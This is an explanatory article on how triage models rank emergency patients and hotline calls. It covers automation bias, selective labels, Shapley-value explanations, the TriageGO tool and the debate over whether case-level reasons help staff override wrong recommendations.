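# Explaining triage models to the staff who use them: trust, overrides and accountability

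## How a triage model orders a queue and what staff decide

Triage means sorting cases by urgency when staff cannot attend to all of them at once. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, and call workers at child-protection hotlines do it when they choose which reports to investigate. Emergency call centres and police forces also triage cases. In the British National Health Service (NHS), clinicians use the information patients give at first contact to help rank them by need and direct them to the right place of care, according to RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS*.

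A triage model is a statistical model that scores incoming cases so that staff can rank them, sort them into urgency levels or pick some out for attention. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, report in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) that the agency has cleared more than 87 such models for medical images alone. But RAND Europe reports that little is known about how well AI-supported triage works in the NHS, or for whom.

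A staff member usually still makes the decision, often within a few minutes and with information the model lacks. Organisations explain the model to staff hoping they will follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Whether an explanation can achieve this depends on what the model computes and when staff can still change what happens to a case.

### From case data to a decision

A triage model uses the information an organisation has on record when a case comes in. This may be age, pulse, blood pressure and the patient's complaint in a hospital, or earlier reports and the family's dealings with courts and welfare offices at a child welfare hotline. From these data, a model fitted to past cases predicts the probability that a specified event will happen within a specified time. The designers have to choose an event that past records contain. A hotline model may therefore predict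 a child's removal from home, which the county records, when the call worker is mainly concerned about harm to the child.

A probability of 0.37 is of little use to a nurse with a full waiting room, so software converts it into a score, a colour or an urgency level. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the hotline tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which sorts the probabilities for each child into twenty bands and displays the highest band for any child on the call. If the band for risk of removal is 18 or higher, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to set the call aside. The bands are calculated statistically, but the county chose the threshold of 18 as a matter of policy and could have set it at 16.

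The score or level then sets the case's place in the queue, at least in principle. *Is the Triage System Welcomed in the Tertiary Hospital* summarises the South African Triage Scale, under which a patient coded orange should see a clinician within 10 minutes and a patient coded yellow within an hour. Actual waits also depend on staffing. *A descriptive study of demographics, triage allocations and patient outcomes* reports that at one private emergency centre in Pretoria in 2018, red patients waited an average of 8 minutes for a doctor, orange patients 18, yellow patients 31 and green patients 32. Triage moved the sickest patients forward, but yellow and green patients waited almost equally long, so separating those two groups more accurately would have saved patients almost no waiting time.

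Staff make the final decision. The model's output, such as a score, a level or a flag, is a recommendation, and a staff decision that departs from it is an override. A nurse can override the model in either direction, by moving up a patient it ranked low or by letting a flagged patient wait.

### Ranking, flagging and proposing a level

Some triage models only sort the waiting cases by score, without marking any as safe to leave. Staff work down the list until the shift or the budget ends, so a case that would get attention on a quiet day may get none on a busy one.

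Other models, such as the radiology devices that Mastrianni and colleagues analysed, flag every case whose score exceeds a threshold. Radiologists would otherwise read scans in order of arrival. The device moves the scans it flags for, say, a blocked brain artery to the front of the queue and leaves the rest in their original order. Two figures describe its accuracy: sensitivity, the share of cases with the disease that it flags, and specificity, the share of cases without the disease that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

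Other models, such as the emergency department tool TriageGO, propose an urgency level for each case, which a member of staff confirms or changes. The level may come from a scale such as the Emergency Severity Index. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department* describes levels 1 and 2 of that index as covering emergent and urgent patients, and levels 3 to 5 as depending on how many resources staff expect a less urgent patient to need.

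How staff override a triage model depends on its design. When the model proposes a level, the nurse has the patient in front of her, and changing the level is a single deliberate act that can appear in the record. When the model only flags cases, overriding it upwards means going to look at a case that nothing has drawn attention to. When it ranks the queue, staff override it by taking a case out of turn, and a manager may find it hard to tell afterwards that they did.

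### A hundred arrivals

Suppose 100 patients arrive at an emergency department and 10 of them will deteriorate. A model flags 20 patients, 8 of whom will deteriorate.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The model flagged 8 of the 10 patients in danger, a sensitivity of 80 per cent, and left 78 of the other 90 unflagged, a specificity of about 87 per cent. Although 12 of its 20 flags are false alarms, a flagged patient is four times as likely to deteriorate as the average arrival (40 per cent against 10) and sixteen times as likely as an unflagged one (40 per cent against 2.5). A nurse who follows up every flag may wrongly conclude that the tool is poor, because most of them will be false alarms.

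The 2 missed patients are among the 80 without a flag, and nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the other 78. If staff examine only flagged cases, nobody examines these 2, and they wait or go home until they deteriorate. Clinical skill and the reasons attached to each flag can't help them, because both apply only to cases that someone looks at. Even if staff judged all 20 flagged patients correctly, they would dismiss the 12 false alarms but still find only 8 of the 10.

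Now suppose that staff see everybody, but see flagged patients first. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all 100 patients are waiting at once and that the flags are scattered evenly over the order of arrival. Without the model, the average place in the queue is 50.5. With it, the average is 10.5 for flagged patients and 60.5 for unflagged patients. The 8 flagged patients in danger move up 40 places on average, as intended. The 2 missed patients move back 10 places on average, mostly because of the 12 false alarms, which account for 480 of the 800 places that unflagged patients lose in total.

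### Following too readily, and not readily enough

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without weighing the available evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a case that needed attention because the model did not flag it, as when a nurse walks past one of the 2 missed patients, who is visibly short of breath. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when she rushes one of the 12 wrongly flagged patients into a resuscitation bay although his pulse and blood pressure are normal. If the hospital's rule is to examine only flagged patients, the nurse never sees the evidence, so the same 2 patients are missed because of the rule rather than her bias.

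The terms come from aviation, where the industry and its regulators had automated cockpits to reduce human error. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA asked whether automation also created new errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested pilots in airline-style cockpit scenarios and attributed both kinds of error to the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, compared students monitoring a simulated flight with and without an automated aid. Those with the aid missed far more of the events that it failed to announce, though they handled more events correctly overall. Participants knew that their gauges were always accurate and could check the aid against them, whereas triage staff seldom have such a reliable check. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the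 second *International AI Safety Report*, apply the concept of automation bias to current AI systems, including those for medical diagnosis.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard a model's recommendations even when they are useful, often after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their five studies, students and online workers made forecasts, such as how well business-school applicants had gone on to do, and then chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model or on a human forecaster. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The tendency is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement, though the earlier experiments they review had mixed results.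 A triage nurse who finds that 12 of 20 flags are false alarms could still lose confidence in the model.

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In the example, staff would follow it on 86 patients and override it on 14. Nobody can do this exactly, because staff must decide before they know whether a patient will deteriorate. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias have mostly used tasks where people could in principle know the right answer, such as whether an instrument has failed, while studies of algorithm aversion have mostly used forecasts, which any forecaster will sometimes get wrong. Triage involves both kinds of task. If a patient flagged at 40 per cent risk stays well, the flag was not necessarily a mistake. Researchers can therefore judge appropriate reliance only over many cases, by checking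 whether staff override the model more often when it is wrong.

### What a queue changes

A doctor who consults software about a single scan can reject the advice based on what she sees in the scan. When software orders a queue, its ranking affects when she opens a scan, or whether she opens it at all. Somebody will notice that a scan was ranked too high as soon as they open it, but a scan ranked too low may be opened late or never, so that mistake is harder to catch.

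Nurses have only a few minutes to assess each patient at triage, and reading a tool's explanation takes up some of that time. In *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors*, a study of emergency nurses, the average triage assessment took 1.41 minutes, and averages in earlier studies ranged from 2.6 to 5.9 minutes. The nurses made more mistakes on the crowded evening shift than at night. Johnson, Gillespie and Vance (2018), in *How interruptions affect the triage process in the emergency department*, observed 118 triage interviews and recorded interruptions in 57 per cent of them. In two-thirds of the interruptions, the nurse stopped the assessment to respond.

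Those minutes also add to other patients' waits. Mastrianni and colleagues calculated the effect for one radiologist reading brain scans, at 30 minutes each, in a moderately busy clinic. The software flags blocked arteries but not subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull that is also urgent. As the threshold for flagging falls, patients with blocked arteries have their scans read sooner, until the software flags about 20 per cent of the scans without a blockage. At that point, patients with a bleed wait just under 15 minutes longer than they would without the software. If the threshold falls further, more false alarms go to the front of the queue, the gain for patients with blocked arteries shrinks, and the extra wait for those with a bleed rises to about 50 minutes. These results come from calculations and simulations of a hypothetical clinic, and with a single radiologist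 the effects are about as large as they can get. They show that a flag delays other patients even when the radiologist correctly dismisses it, because she has to read the scan first.

Mistakes at the bottom of a queue also tend to stay out of the records. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that the Allegheny hotline's data show whether a child was later removed from home only for calls that a worker chose to investigate. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. A model trained on such records estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability of outcome Y given case data X among cases like those that staff chose to investigate (D = 1). The hotline needs P(Y | X), the probability for any call that comes in. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of the same problem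 from studies in medical testing, child welfare and policing.

A model trained only on patients whom doctors chose to test can rank untested patients worse than guessing would. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to predict which patients would go on to a stent or bypass operation. The training data came only from patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive test. Given one such patient who had a stent or bypass and one who did not, the models scored the first higher 74 to 77 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. For patients who had no test, the researchers checked the scores against deaths and other major cardiac events over the next 30 days, and the figure was 38 to 48 per cent.

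The reversal comes from how doctors select patients for testing. They send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for the test only if something else alarms them, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG is therefore associated with disease that the ECG cannot show, and the model learns to treat it as a sign of danger. In the researchers' simulation, for the most normal-looking input, the odds of hidden disease are six times higher among the tested than in the whole population, and fall to about a fifth among the untested. Cardiac events are an imperfect stand-in for missed disease, but this does not fully explain the result, since models trained on the kinds of heart attack that do show on an ECG still reached 68 to 71 per cent.

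Staff, like models, learn from selective records. Nurses and call workers discover a false alarm within minutes but a missed case late or never, so experience gives them reasons to doubt a flag but little reason to doubt the model when it doesn't flag a case.

### Trust, reliance and accountability

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that something or someone will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose by it. Reliance is her resulting behaviour. Trust inclines people to rely on a tool, but workload, lack of time and the effort of using it can also affect whether they do. Lee and See also separate calibration, how well a person's trust matches what the tool can do, from resolution, how finely her trust follows differences in its capability. A nurse who knows that 40 per cent of flags are sound has well-calibrated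 trust, but in a batch of 20 flags she may still have no idea which 12 to doubt.

A manager also cannot tell how much staff trust the tool from how often they follow it. In their study of the hotline's erroneous scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a call worker may accept a score as a fair estimate of risk and still decide against it, because a recent investigation or something the caller said matters more. Another worker may think the score is worthless but follow it to avoid asking a supervisor for approval.

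Accountability is the duty to give reasons for a decision and bear its consequences. It can fall on the worker, on the organisation that adopted the tool and set its threshold, or on the supplier. Whether the worker trusted the model or relied on it doesn't settle who is accountable. In the earlier example, a nurse who left the 2 missed patients unexamined relied on the model, whether or not she trusted it. If she did so because the hospital had told her to see only flagged patients, the hospital must also justify that instruction.

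## The case for showing reasons with every recommendation

The most direct way to help staff use a triage model well is to show them the reasons for each recommendation. A nurse would see that the model proposes level 2 for a patient and also why, for example because of his age and fast breathing. Reasons that concern one case and appear beside its recommendation are called a case-level explanation.

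The argument for showing reasons is that a nurse can combine her own knowledge of the patient with the model's recommendation only if she knows what the recommendation already takes into account. Suppose the model proposes level 3 and the patient's daughter then mentions that he fainted this morning. Whether the nurse should move him to a more urgent level depends partly on whether level 3 already reflects the fainting, and she can't tell that from the level alone.

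### What staff could do with a reason

The simplest benefit of showing reasons is that staff can catch bad data. Suppose a nurse types a respiratory rate of 36 breaths a minute when she meant 16, and the model proposes level 2 for a patient who looks comfortable. If the screen shows only the level, she has to wonder whether the model has detected something she missed. If it also gives "respiratory rate 36" as the main reason, she can see that the patient is breathing normally and correct the entry. Similarly, a call worker at a child-protection hotline could catch a wrong record if she saw that a high score came mostly from court proceedings against another man with the father's name.

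Reasons also help staff notice when the model lacked information. Suppose it proposes level 4 for a patient and shows normal vital signs and no recorded medical problems as the reasons. The patient has just told the nurse that he had a heart attack last year in another city. She can now see that the recommendation rests on an incomplete record, and she can give him a more urgent level. Omission errors begin with recommendations like this one, which give staff no cause for alarm, so the argument supports showing reasons for low-urgency recommendations as well as high-urgency ones. The argument is weaker for tools that only flag cases, because staff may never open the unflagged ones.

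Staff may also have to justify their decisions to other people. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk*, point out that a triage nurse stays responsible for the level she assigns and may need to explain why she accepted or overrode the model's. If a doctor asks why a patient is in the resuscitation bay, it isn't enough to say that the model recommended it, and the law may entitle the patient to a better explanation.

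Reasons can also protect staff who disagree with the model. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), a junior doctor said that such tools become bargaining chips within a clinical team, because people trust data in black and white over somebody's intuition. If a nurse can see that a score rests on a pulse she took just after the patient ran for a bus, she can raise a specific objection that her colleagues can check.

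Over months, staff might also learn from the reasons when to trust the tool. All flags look alike without reasons, but a nurse who sees them may notice that flags for a fast pulse in anxious young patients usually come to nothing, while those for low oxygen seldom do. To notice this, she must find out what happened to the patients afterwards. Jeremiah Hinson, an emergency physician who helped develop the triage tool TriageGO, told Brooks in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* that emergency staff very rarely find out. Hinson (2023) writes that the tool's outcome data now help staff in his department learn from practice.

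Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, make a careful case for explanations in general practice. They want explanations to support "calibrated trust not persuasion", and accept that badly designed ones can make staff rely on a tool too much. Their ideal explanation briefly lists the main reasons for escalating a case, indicates uncertainty and includes a prompt about overriding the model in risky borderline cases. It also gives the patient advice, consistent with those reasons, on what to do if things get worse. They say two nearly identical patients should not get different reasons, because staff who notice the inconsistency will lose confidence in the tool. Their article is an opinion piece, and they did not test this design.

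### Dividing a score among its inputs

The main reasons on such a list usually come from a feature attribution, which gives each input, or feature, a share of the score. This is easy for a simple points scale, because the points for each input are the attribution. In most machine-learning models, however, the effect of one input depends on the others. *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (2018) evaluates a forerunner of TriageGO that used a random forest. This kind of model averages the outputs of many decision trees, so nobody can read the contribution of a patient's age directly from the result.

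Suppose a model uses only respiratory rate and age. With neither input, it predicts the baseline risk of 10 per cent. For one patient, it predicts 20 per cent from his respiratory rate alone, 14 per cent from his age alone, and 34 per cent from both. How many of the 24 extra points are attributed to his respiratory rate depends on the order in which the inputs are added. Respiratory rate adds 10 points if it goes in first and 20 if it goes in after age.

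The economist Lloyd Shapley solved an equivalent problem in 1953, when he worked out how to divide winnings among players who earn more together than apart. He gave each player the average of what that player adds to the winnings, taken over every order in which the players could join the group.

| Order | Respiratory rate adds | Age adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate first | 10 (from 10 to 20) | 14 (from 20 to 34) | 24 |
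| Age first | 20 (from 14 to 34) | 4 (from 10 to 14) | 24 |
| Average | 15 | 9 | 24 |

For a model with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the risk that the model predicts from the inputs in *S* alone, so the second bracket is what *i* adds to them. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, *S* is either empty or contains the other input, and each possibility has a weight of one half. This gives ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (34 − 14) = 15 points for respiratory rate and ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (34 − 20) = 9 points for age.

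The attributions always add up to the difference between the baseline and the prediction, because every order of adding the inputs starts at the baseline and ends at the prediction. But they don't show how the inputs combine. Respiratory rate alone adds 10 points and age alone adds 4. The other 10 points arise only because this patient is both old and breathing fast. The formula splits those 10 points equally between the two inputs, and a nurse who sees only "15" and "9" can't tell that they include a shared effect.

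She could also misuse the figures. If she discovers that the respiratory rate was mistyped, she may subtract its 15 points and conclude that the risk is 19 per cent, when the model predicts 14 per cent from age alone. She should correct the entry and let the software recalculate the risk.

Applying the formula involves choices that staff never see. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software typically fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. The attributions therefore depend on who those patients are. Being 75 may account for much of a man's score when he is compared with all arrivals, but almost none of it when he is compared with other elderly patients. The number of sets of inputs also doubles with each extra input, reaching 4,096 for a model with 12 inputs, so software often approximates the formula or uses shortcuts that suit a particular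 type of model.

Other attribution methods can give different reasons from Shapley's rule for the same prediction. Rahman and colleagues interviewed clinicians and showed them the records of two patients whose deterioration a model had correctly predicted, each with the top three reasons from each of two attribution methods. For one patient, the vital sign that had set off the alarm was first on one method's list and missing from the other's. A nurse who used the list without that vital sign to check for a typing error would have checked the wrong entries.

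### Other forms an explanation can take

Triage nurses have little time to study percentages, so developers may turn the attributions into a short written rationale. The software picks the largest contributions and fits them into stock phrases, such as "Higher risk because of fast breathing and age over 75". A nurse can read this at a glance, but she can't tell whether fast breathing accounts for most of the risk or only slightly more of it than age does. She also doesn't see the smaller contributions, which together may outweigh the two on the screen. Tools with fixed rules avoid this problem because the rationale can give the rule that applied.

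A language model can propose a triage level and write a fuller rationale for it. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, published a test of one that did both, using the Emergency Severity Index. The model chose exactly the right level in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent for human staff in earlier research. In 90 per cent of cases, its rationale cited the same risk factors as the triage handbook. If both figures cover the same cases, the model cited the right risk factors but chose the wrong level at least a third of the time. Most of its wrong levels were too urgent, since it rated only 2 patients in 100 as less urgent than they were. Even so, a nurse who judged its levels by the quality of its reasoning would have accepted many wrong ones.

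A language model's rationale also may not describe how the model arrived at the triage level. Some researchers give the model guideline passages and real past cases to draw on, hoping to make its reasoning more reliable.

Past cases can also serve as an explanation. The software finds, for example, the 20 earlier patients whose data are closest to the new patient's and shows what happened to them. If 7 of the 20 went to intensive care, the nurse may find that easier to picture than a percentage, and she can judge whether this patient resembles the others. Her judgement is needed because a measure of closeness that gives little weight to the patient's complaint could match a man with chest pain to one with a sprained ankle. Past outcomes also depend on what staff did at the time. Some of the 13 who stayed out of intensive care may have done so because a nurse got them to a doctor quickly.

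A range around a predicted risk shows staff how far to rely on the figure. A risk of 34 per cent already reflects uncertainty about what will happen to the patient, but the estimate may itself be more or less reliable. The plausible range might be 30 to 38 per cent for a common type of patient with a complete record, and 15 to 60 per cent for an unusual patient with no medical history on file. With the wider range, the nurse has more reason to go by her own assessment.

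A counterfactual describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the recommendation, such as "With a respiratory rate below 22, the proposed level would be 3". The software finds one by searching for the inputs closest to the patient's own for which the model proposes a different level. This helps a nurse who doubts a measurement, because she can count the breaths again and knows which result would change the level. But the closest change may be something like "If the patient were 12 years younger", which may describe the model correctly but gives her nothing to check or do. Several changes may also lead to the same new level, so the designers have to decide which ones staff will see.

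### TriageGO at the triage desk

TriageGO proposes a triage level and gives a written rationale based on Shapley values. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it, partly because nurses' assessments are subjective. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department*, two nurses who evaluate the same patient sometimes disagree.

Until the recommendation appears, the nurse works much as she would without the tool. Hinson told Brooks that the developers deliberately chose inputs that triage nurses already collect. The nurse enters the patient's age and sex, how he arrived, his main complaint and his vital signs: heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and blood pressure. The software adds any active medical problems from his electronic record. If the record has no history, Hinson says, the model allows for uncertainty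 about whether he has medical problems.

When the nurse moves to the next screen, the software predicts the patient's risk of three outcomes: critical care, emergency surgery and admission to hospital. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) defines critical care as death in hospital or admission to intensive care, and emergency surgery as surgery within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery reaches a set threshold, the software proposes level 1 or 2. For less urgent patients, the risk of admission guides the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5. The developers fit the models to each hospital's past patients.

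Within seconds, the nurse sees the proposed level and the main reasons for it in plain language. To use the reasons well, she has to remember what the model predicts, which for levels 3 to 5 is admission. A patient's age may make doctors more likely to admit him without making his case more urgent. "Age" would then accurately explain the score but be a weak reason to see him sooner.

The nurse then accepts the proposed level or enters another. Levin and colleagues write that nurses remain free to depart from the recommendation. Hinson told Brooks, however, that most hospitals using the tool allow nurses to move only one level up or down. In such a hospital, a nurse who saw that the model had missed last year's heart attack could move the patient from level 4 to level 3, but not to level 2, even if she had good grounds for doing so.

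These accounts come largely from people with a financial interest in the tool. Levin, Hinson and the university are entitled to royalties from it, and both men work for a subsidiary of Danaher, the company that funded the 2026 study. Levin and colleagues report shorter stays after three emergency departments adopted TriageGO, but they evaluated the tool as a whole, so their comparison can't show how much the reasons contributed.

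### What clinicians and nurses say they want

Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units between February and July 2024. Eleven of the 14 had used software that supports clinical decisions, none of it AI-driven, and the other three worked with paper charts. The interviewees saw a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient's vital signs will trigger an early warning alert.

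Most of them saw an explanation as a prompt to examine the patient. Twelve said it should lead to a review and staff should weigh it with everything else they know. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in blood pressure, and saw less use in routine facts such as how long the patient had been in hospital. Nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses included, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. Each figure is the number of people who raised that point in an open conversation, so the others did not necessarily disagree.

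The interviews give only partial support to showing reasons with *every* recommendation. Seven participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, and one senior nurse wondered whether staff would want them at all. Participants saw more need for reasons in complex cases, and some thought junior staff would need them more than senior staff. One senior doctor was already willing to trust the tool with a task like triage, saying he would let it list which patients to see first but not choose a drug or a dose. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as staff gain experience with it. That is plausible, but they interviewed each person only once, about a prototype, so they could not observe this change.

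A more serious difficulty is that clinicians preferred explanations that matched their own thinking. Twelve of the 14 said that agreement with their view of the patient increased their trust, while only four said that a plausible explanation could reinforce or challenge that view. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and participants were largely untroubled when two methods gave different reasons for the same alert. But Rahman and colleagues had chosen only cases in which the prediction was correct, where ignoring a poor explanation does little harm. The argument for showing reasons depends on what clinicians do when an alert is wrong, which these interviews did not test.

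Between June and August 2025, Jiang and colleagues invited all 196 eligible triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals to fill in a questionnaire, and analysed 162 valid responses. Every respondent had used the same AI triage system for at least three months. The system uses vital signs and the patient's complaint to suggest a triage level, with supporting information, and the nurse decides which level to assign. Respondents rated statements about the system on a scale from 1 to 7.

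Nurses who thought the system gave clear reasons for its recommendations had a better opinion of using it. Other things being equal, a nurse who rated its explainability one standard deviation higher had an attitude score about 0.39 standard deviations higher. The corresponding figure was 0.48 for how well the system fitted triage work, and 0.40 for psychological safety, here meaning a nurse's sense that she can use, question or override the system, or report concerns about it, without being blamed. Nurses with a better opinion of the system were also more willing to keep using it. This link seemed weaker among those who worried about errors and liability, but the difference was small and statistically uncertain.

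Clear reasons may not be enough to get nurses to challenge a triage model's mistakes. In the survey, nurses who found the system's reasons clear were about as likely as others to feel safe questioning it. A nurse may understand why a proposed level is wrong and still accept it because she expects to get into trouble if she overrides the model and the patient deteriorates. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals set out when nurses should accept, question or override a recommendation, and let them report problems without blame, but the survey did not test either measure.

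The survey also cannot show what effect explanations have, because all the nurses used the same system and there was no comparison between staff who received reasons and staff who did not. The differences in perceived explainability are between nurses, and a nurse who likes the system may rate everything about it more generously, including its reasons. Jiang and colleagues did not record how often nurses overrode the system or whether its triage levels were right. A nurse could value the reasons highly, use the system every day and still make the same mistakes by following it. Showing that explanations improve decisions requires comparing what staff decide with and without them, including in cases where the model is wrong.

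## The case that reasons persuade staff without informing them

Critics of case-level explanations accept that staff like to see reasons, but object that reasons make a recommendation more convincing whether it is right or wrong. A nurse who reads them may follow the model more often without getting better at noticing when she shouldn't.

According to this argument, a nurse who reads "age 81" and "three admissions in the past year" beside a proposed level 2 learns how the model arrived at that level but nothing new about the patient, whose age and admissions were already in his record. If he has only come to have a dressing changed, he can safely wait, even though the reasons are accurate because the model did give weight to both facts.

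Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls such recommendations "plausible but wrong". In its example, a program classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Anyone who read only the highlighted words would agree with the program.

Reasons can also calm a nurse who ought to be worried. If a patient forgot to mention last year's heart attack, "Normal vital signs, no recorded medical problems" would reassure her. The same words would alert her to an incomplete record if he had just mentioned it. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, say after-the-fact reasons give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better.

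Reading the reasons also takes time. In the study of emergency nurses mentioned earlier, a triage assessment took 1.41 minutes on average. Spending 15 seconds on reasons would make such an assessment more than a sixth longer and add 25 minutes over 100 patients. The people still waiting would wait longer even if the reasons never changed a decision.

### Reasons that misstate the calculation

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. The reasons discussed so far have been faithful, but many explanations are not. The reasons given for a complex model's output are usually post-hoc, meaning that separate software generates them after the prediction. One common method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on cases close to the patient's and presents the weights in that formula as the reasons.

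Suppose a model adds risk only when oxygen saturation is below 93 per cent, and a patient's is 94. LIME fits a simple formula to nearby cases, some of which will fall below 93, so the formula may add a little risk for every point lost. The nurse then reads that low oxygen raised this patient's score, when it added nothing.

It is hard to know how common such errors are in triage. *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* reports, from its own meta-analysis, that LIME and Shapley-based methods are only 30 to 40 per cent faithful to models that read medical images. A triage model with a dozen named inputs is probably easier to approximate than one that works from pixels. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that small changes to the input can alter the reasons.

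Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a study in which three neural networks graded dementia from brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82 per cent. The explanation method LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. Some of the explanations may have been wrong, or the networks may have used different regions. A doctor who saw only one network's explanation could not tell which was the case.

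### What a nurse can check at the desk

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. They think its faithfulness matters much less for a single decision. They give the example of software that solves a maze and draws the path. Finding a path may require searching the whole maze, but anyone can trace the drawn one and check whether it crosses a wall.

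Nurses can check some of the reasons a triage model gives. If the screen shows "heart rate 188" as the main reason for a high urgency level, the nurse can take the patient's pulse, find that it is 88 and correct the entry. If the reason is "three admissions in the past year, 6 points", she can confirm the admissions, but not whether they should add 6 points. That depends on what happened to thousands of other patients, which she can't look up while people are waiting. She can only assess the patient herself, as she would have done without the explanation.

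Even the pulse check catches only bad data. It doesn't show whether the model gives correct data the wrong weight or lacks a fact that matters. A wrong reason also doesn't prove that the level is wrong. A patient with a mistyped pulse may still belong at level 2 because of his breathing, just as a maze may have a way out even if the drawn path crosses a wall. The nurse still has to rerun the model or judge the case from scratch.

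People may also skip a check they could make. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of doing the task alone and against accepting the answer unchecked, which takes no effort but risks a mistake. They tested this in five studies with 731 online workers, who had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80 per cent.

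Highlighting the AI's path led participants to accept fewer of its wrong answers in the largest mazes, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Spelling out the path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, because participants had to work through the words and match them to the maze. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. A nurse who reads a paragraph of rationale must similarly match the text to the patient.

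These experiments favored explanations in one respect. The researchers drew every wrong path through a wall, so each mistake was visible. The reasons given for a wrong triage level may contain no visible flaw.

To see whether the rule held more widely, Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from published studies by whether the explanation allowed people to check the answer. In the 5 where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. That happened in only 3 of the other 24, and in those 3 it also happened when people saw just the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The split may be so clean partly because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were known. The 5 successes involved mazes, trivia and questions about texts, where people can confirm the answer on the spot, but staff can't immediately confirm a prediction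 that a patient will deteriorate tonight.

Defenders of explanations can accept much of this. Fok and Weld grant that an explanation sometimes exposes an obvious fault, as when a lung cancer model highlights a mark outside the lung, and that faithful explanations may teach people over time what a model can do. They also accept that some explanations are easier to check than others. By their argument, a triage tool could still usefully show the measurements behind a level and any gaps in the record, since a nurse can check those quickly, but there would be much less reason to show weights.

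### Validation in place of reasons

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that current methods of explaining models are unlikely to deliver what supporters promise for decisions about individual patients, including trust among staff, insight into how the model decides and protection against bias. They want hospitals to rely instead on thorough validation, which means testing the model's predictions against outcomes for patients whose data the developers did not use, including patients at other hospitals.

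This proposal is attractive because validation directly measures whether the model is right, while reasons give staff at best a clue. It also suits a different standard of good reliance. Since a nurse can't know in advance which flagged patients will deteriorate, Fok and Weld would judge her by whether she followed whichever was more likely to be right, her own assessment or the model's.

If validation shows that a tool's flags are usually correct but that it often misses patients with no medical history on file, a staff member can accept the flags and spend spare minutes on unflagged patients with empty records. This doesn't require explanations of individual cases.

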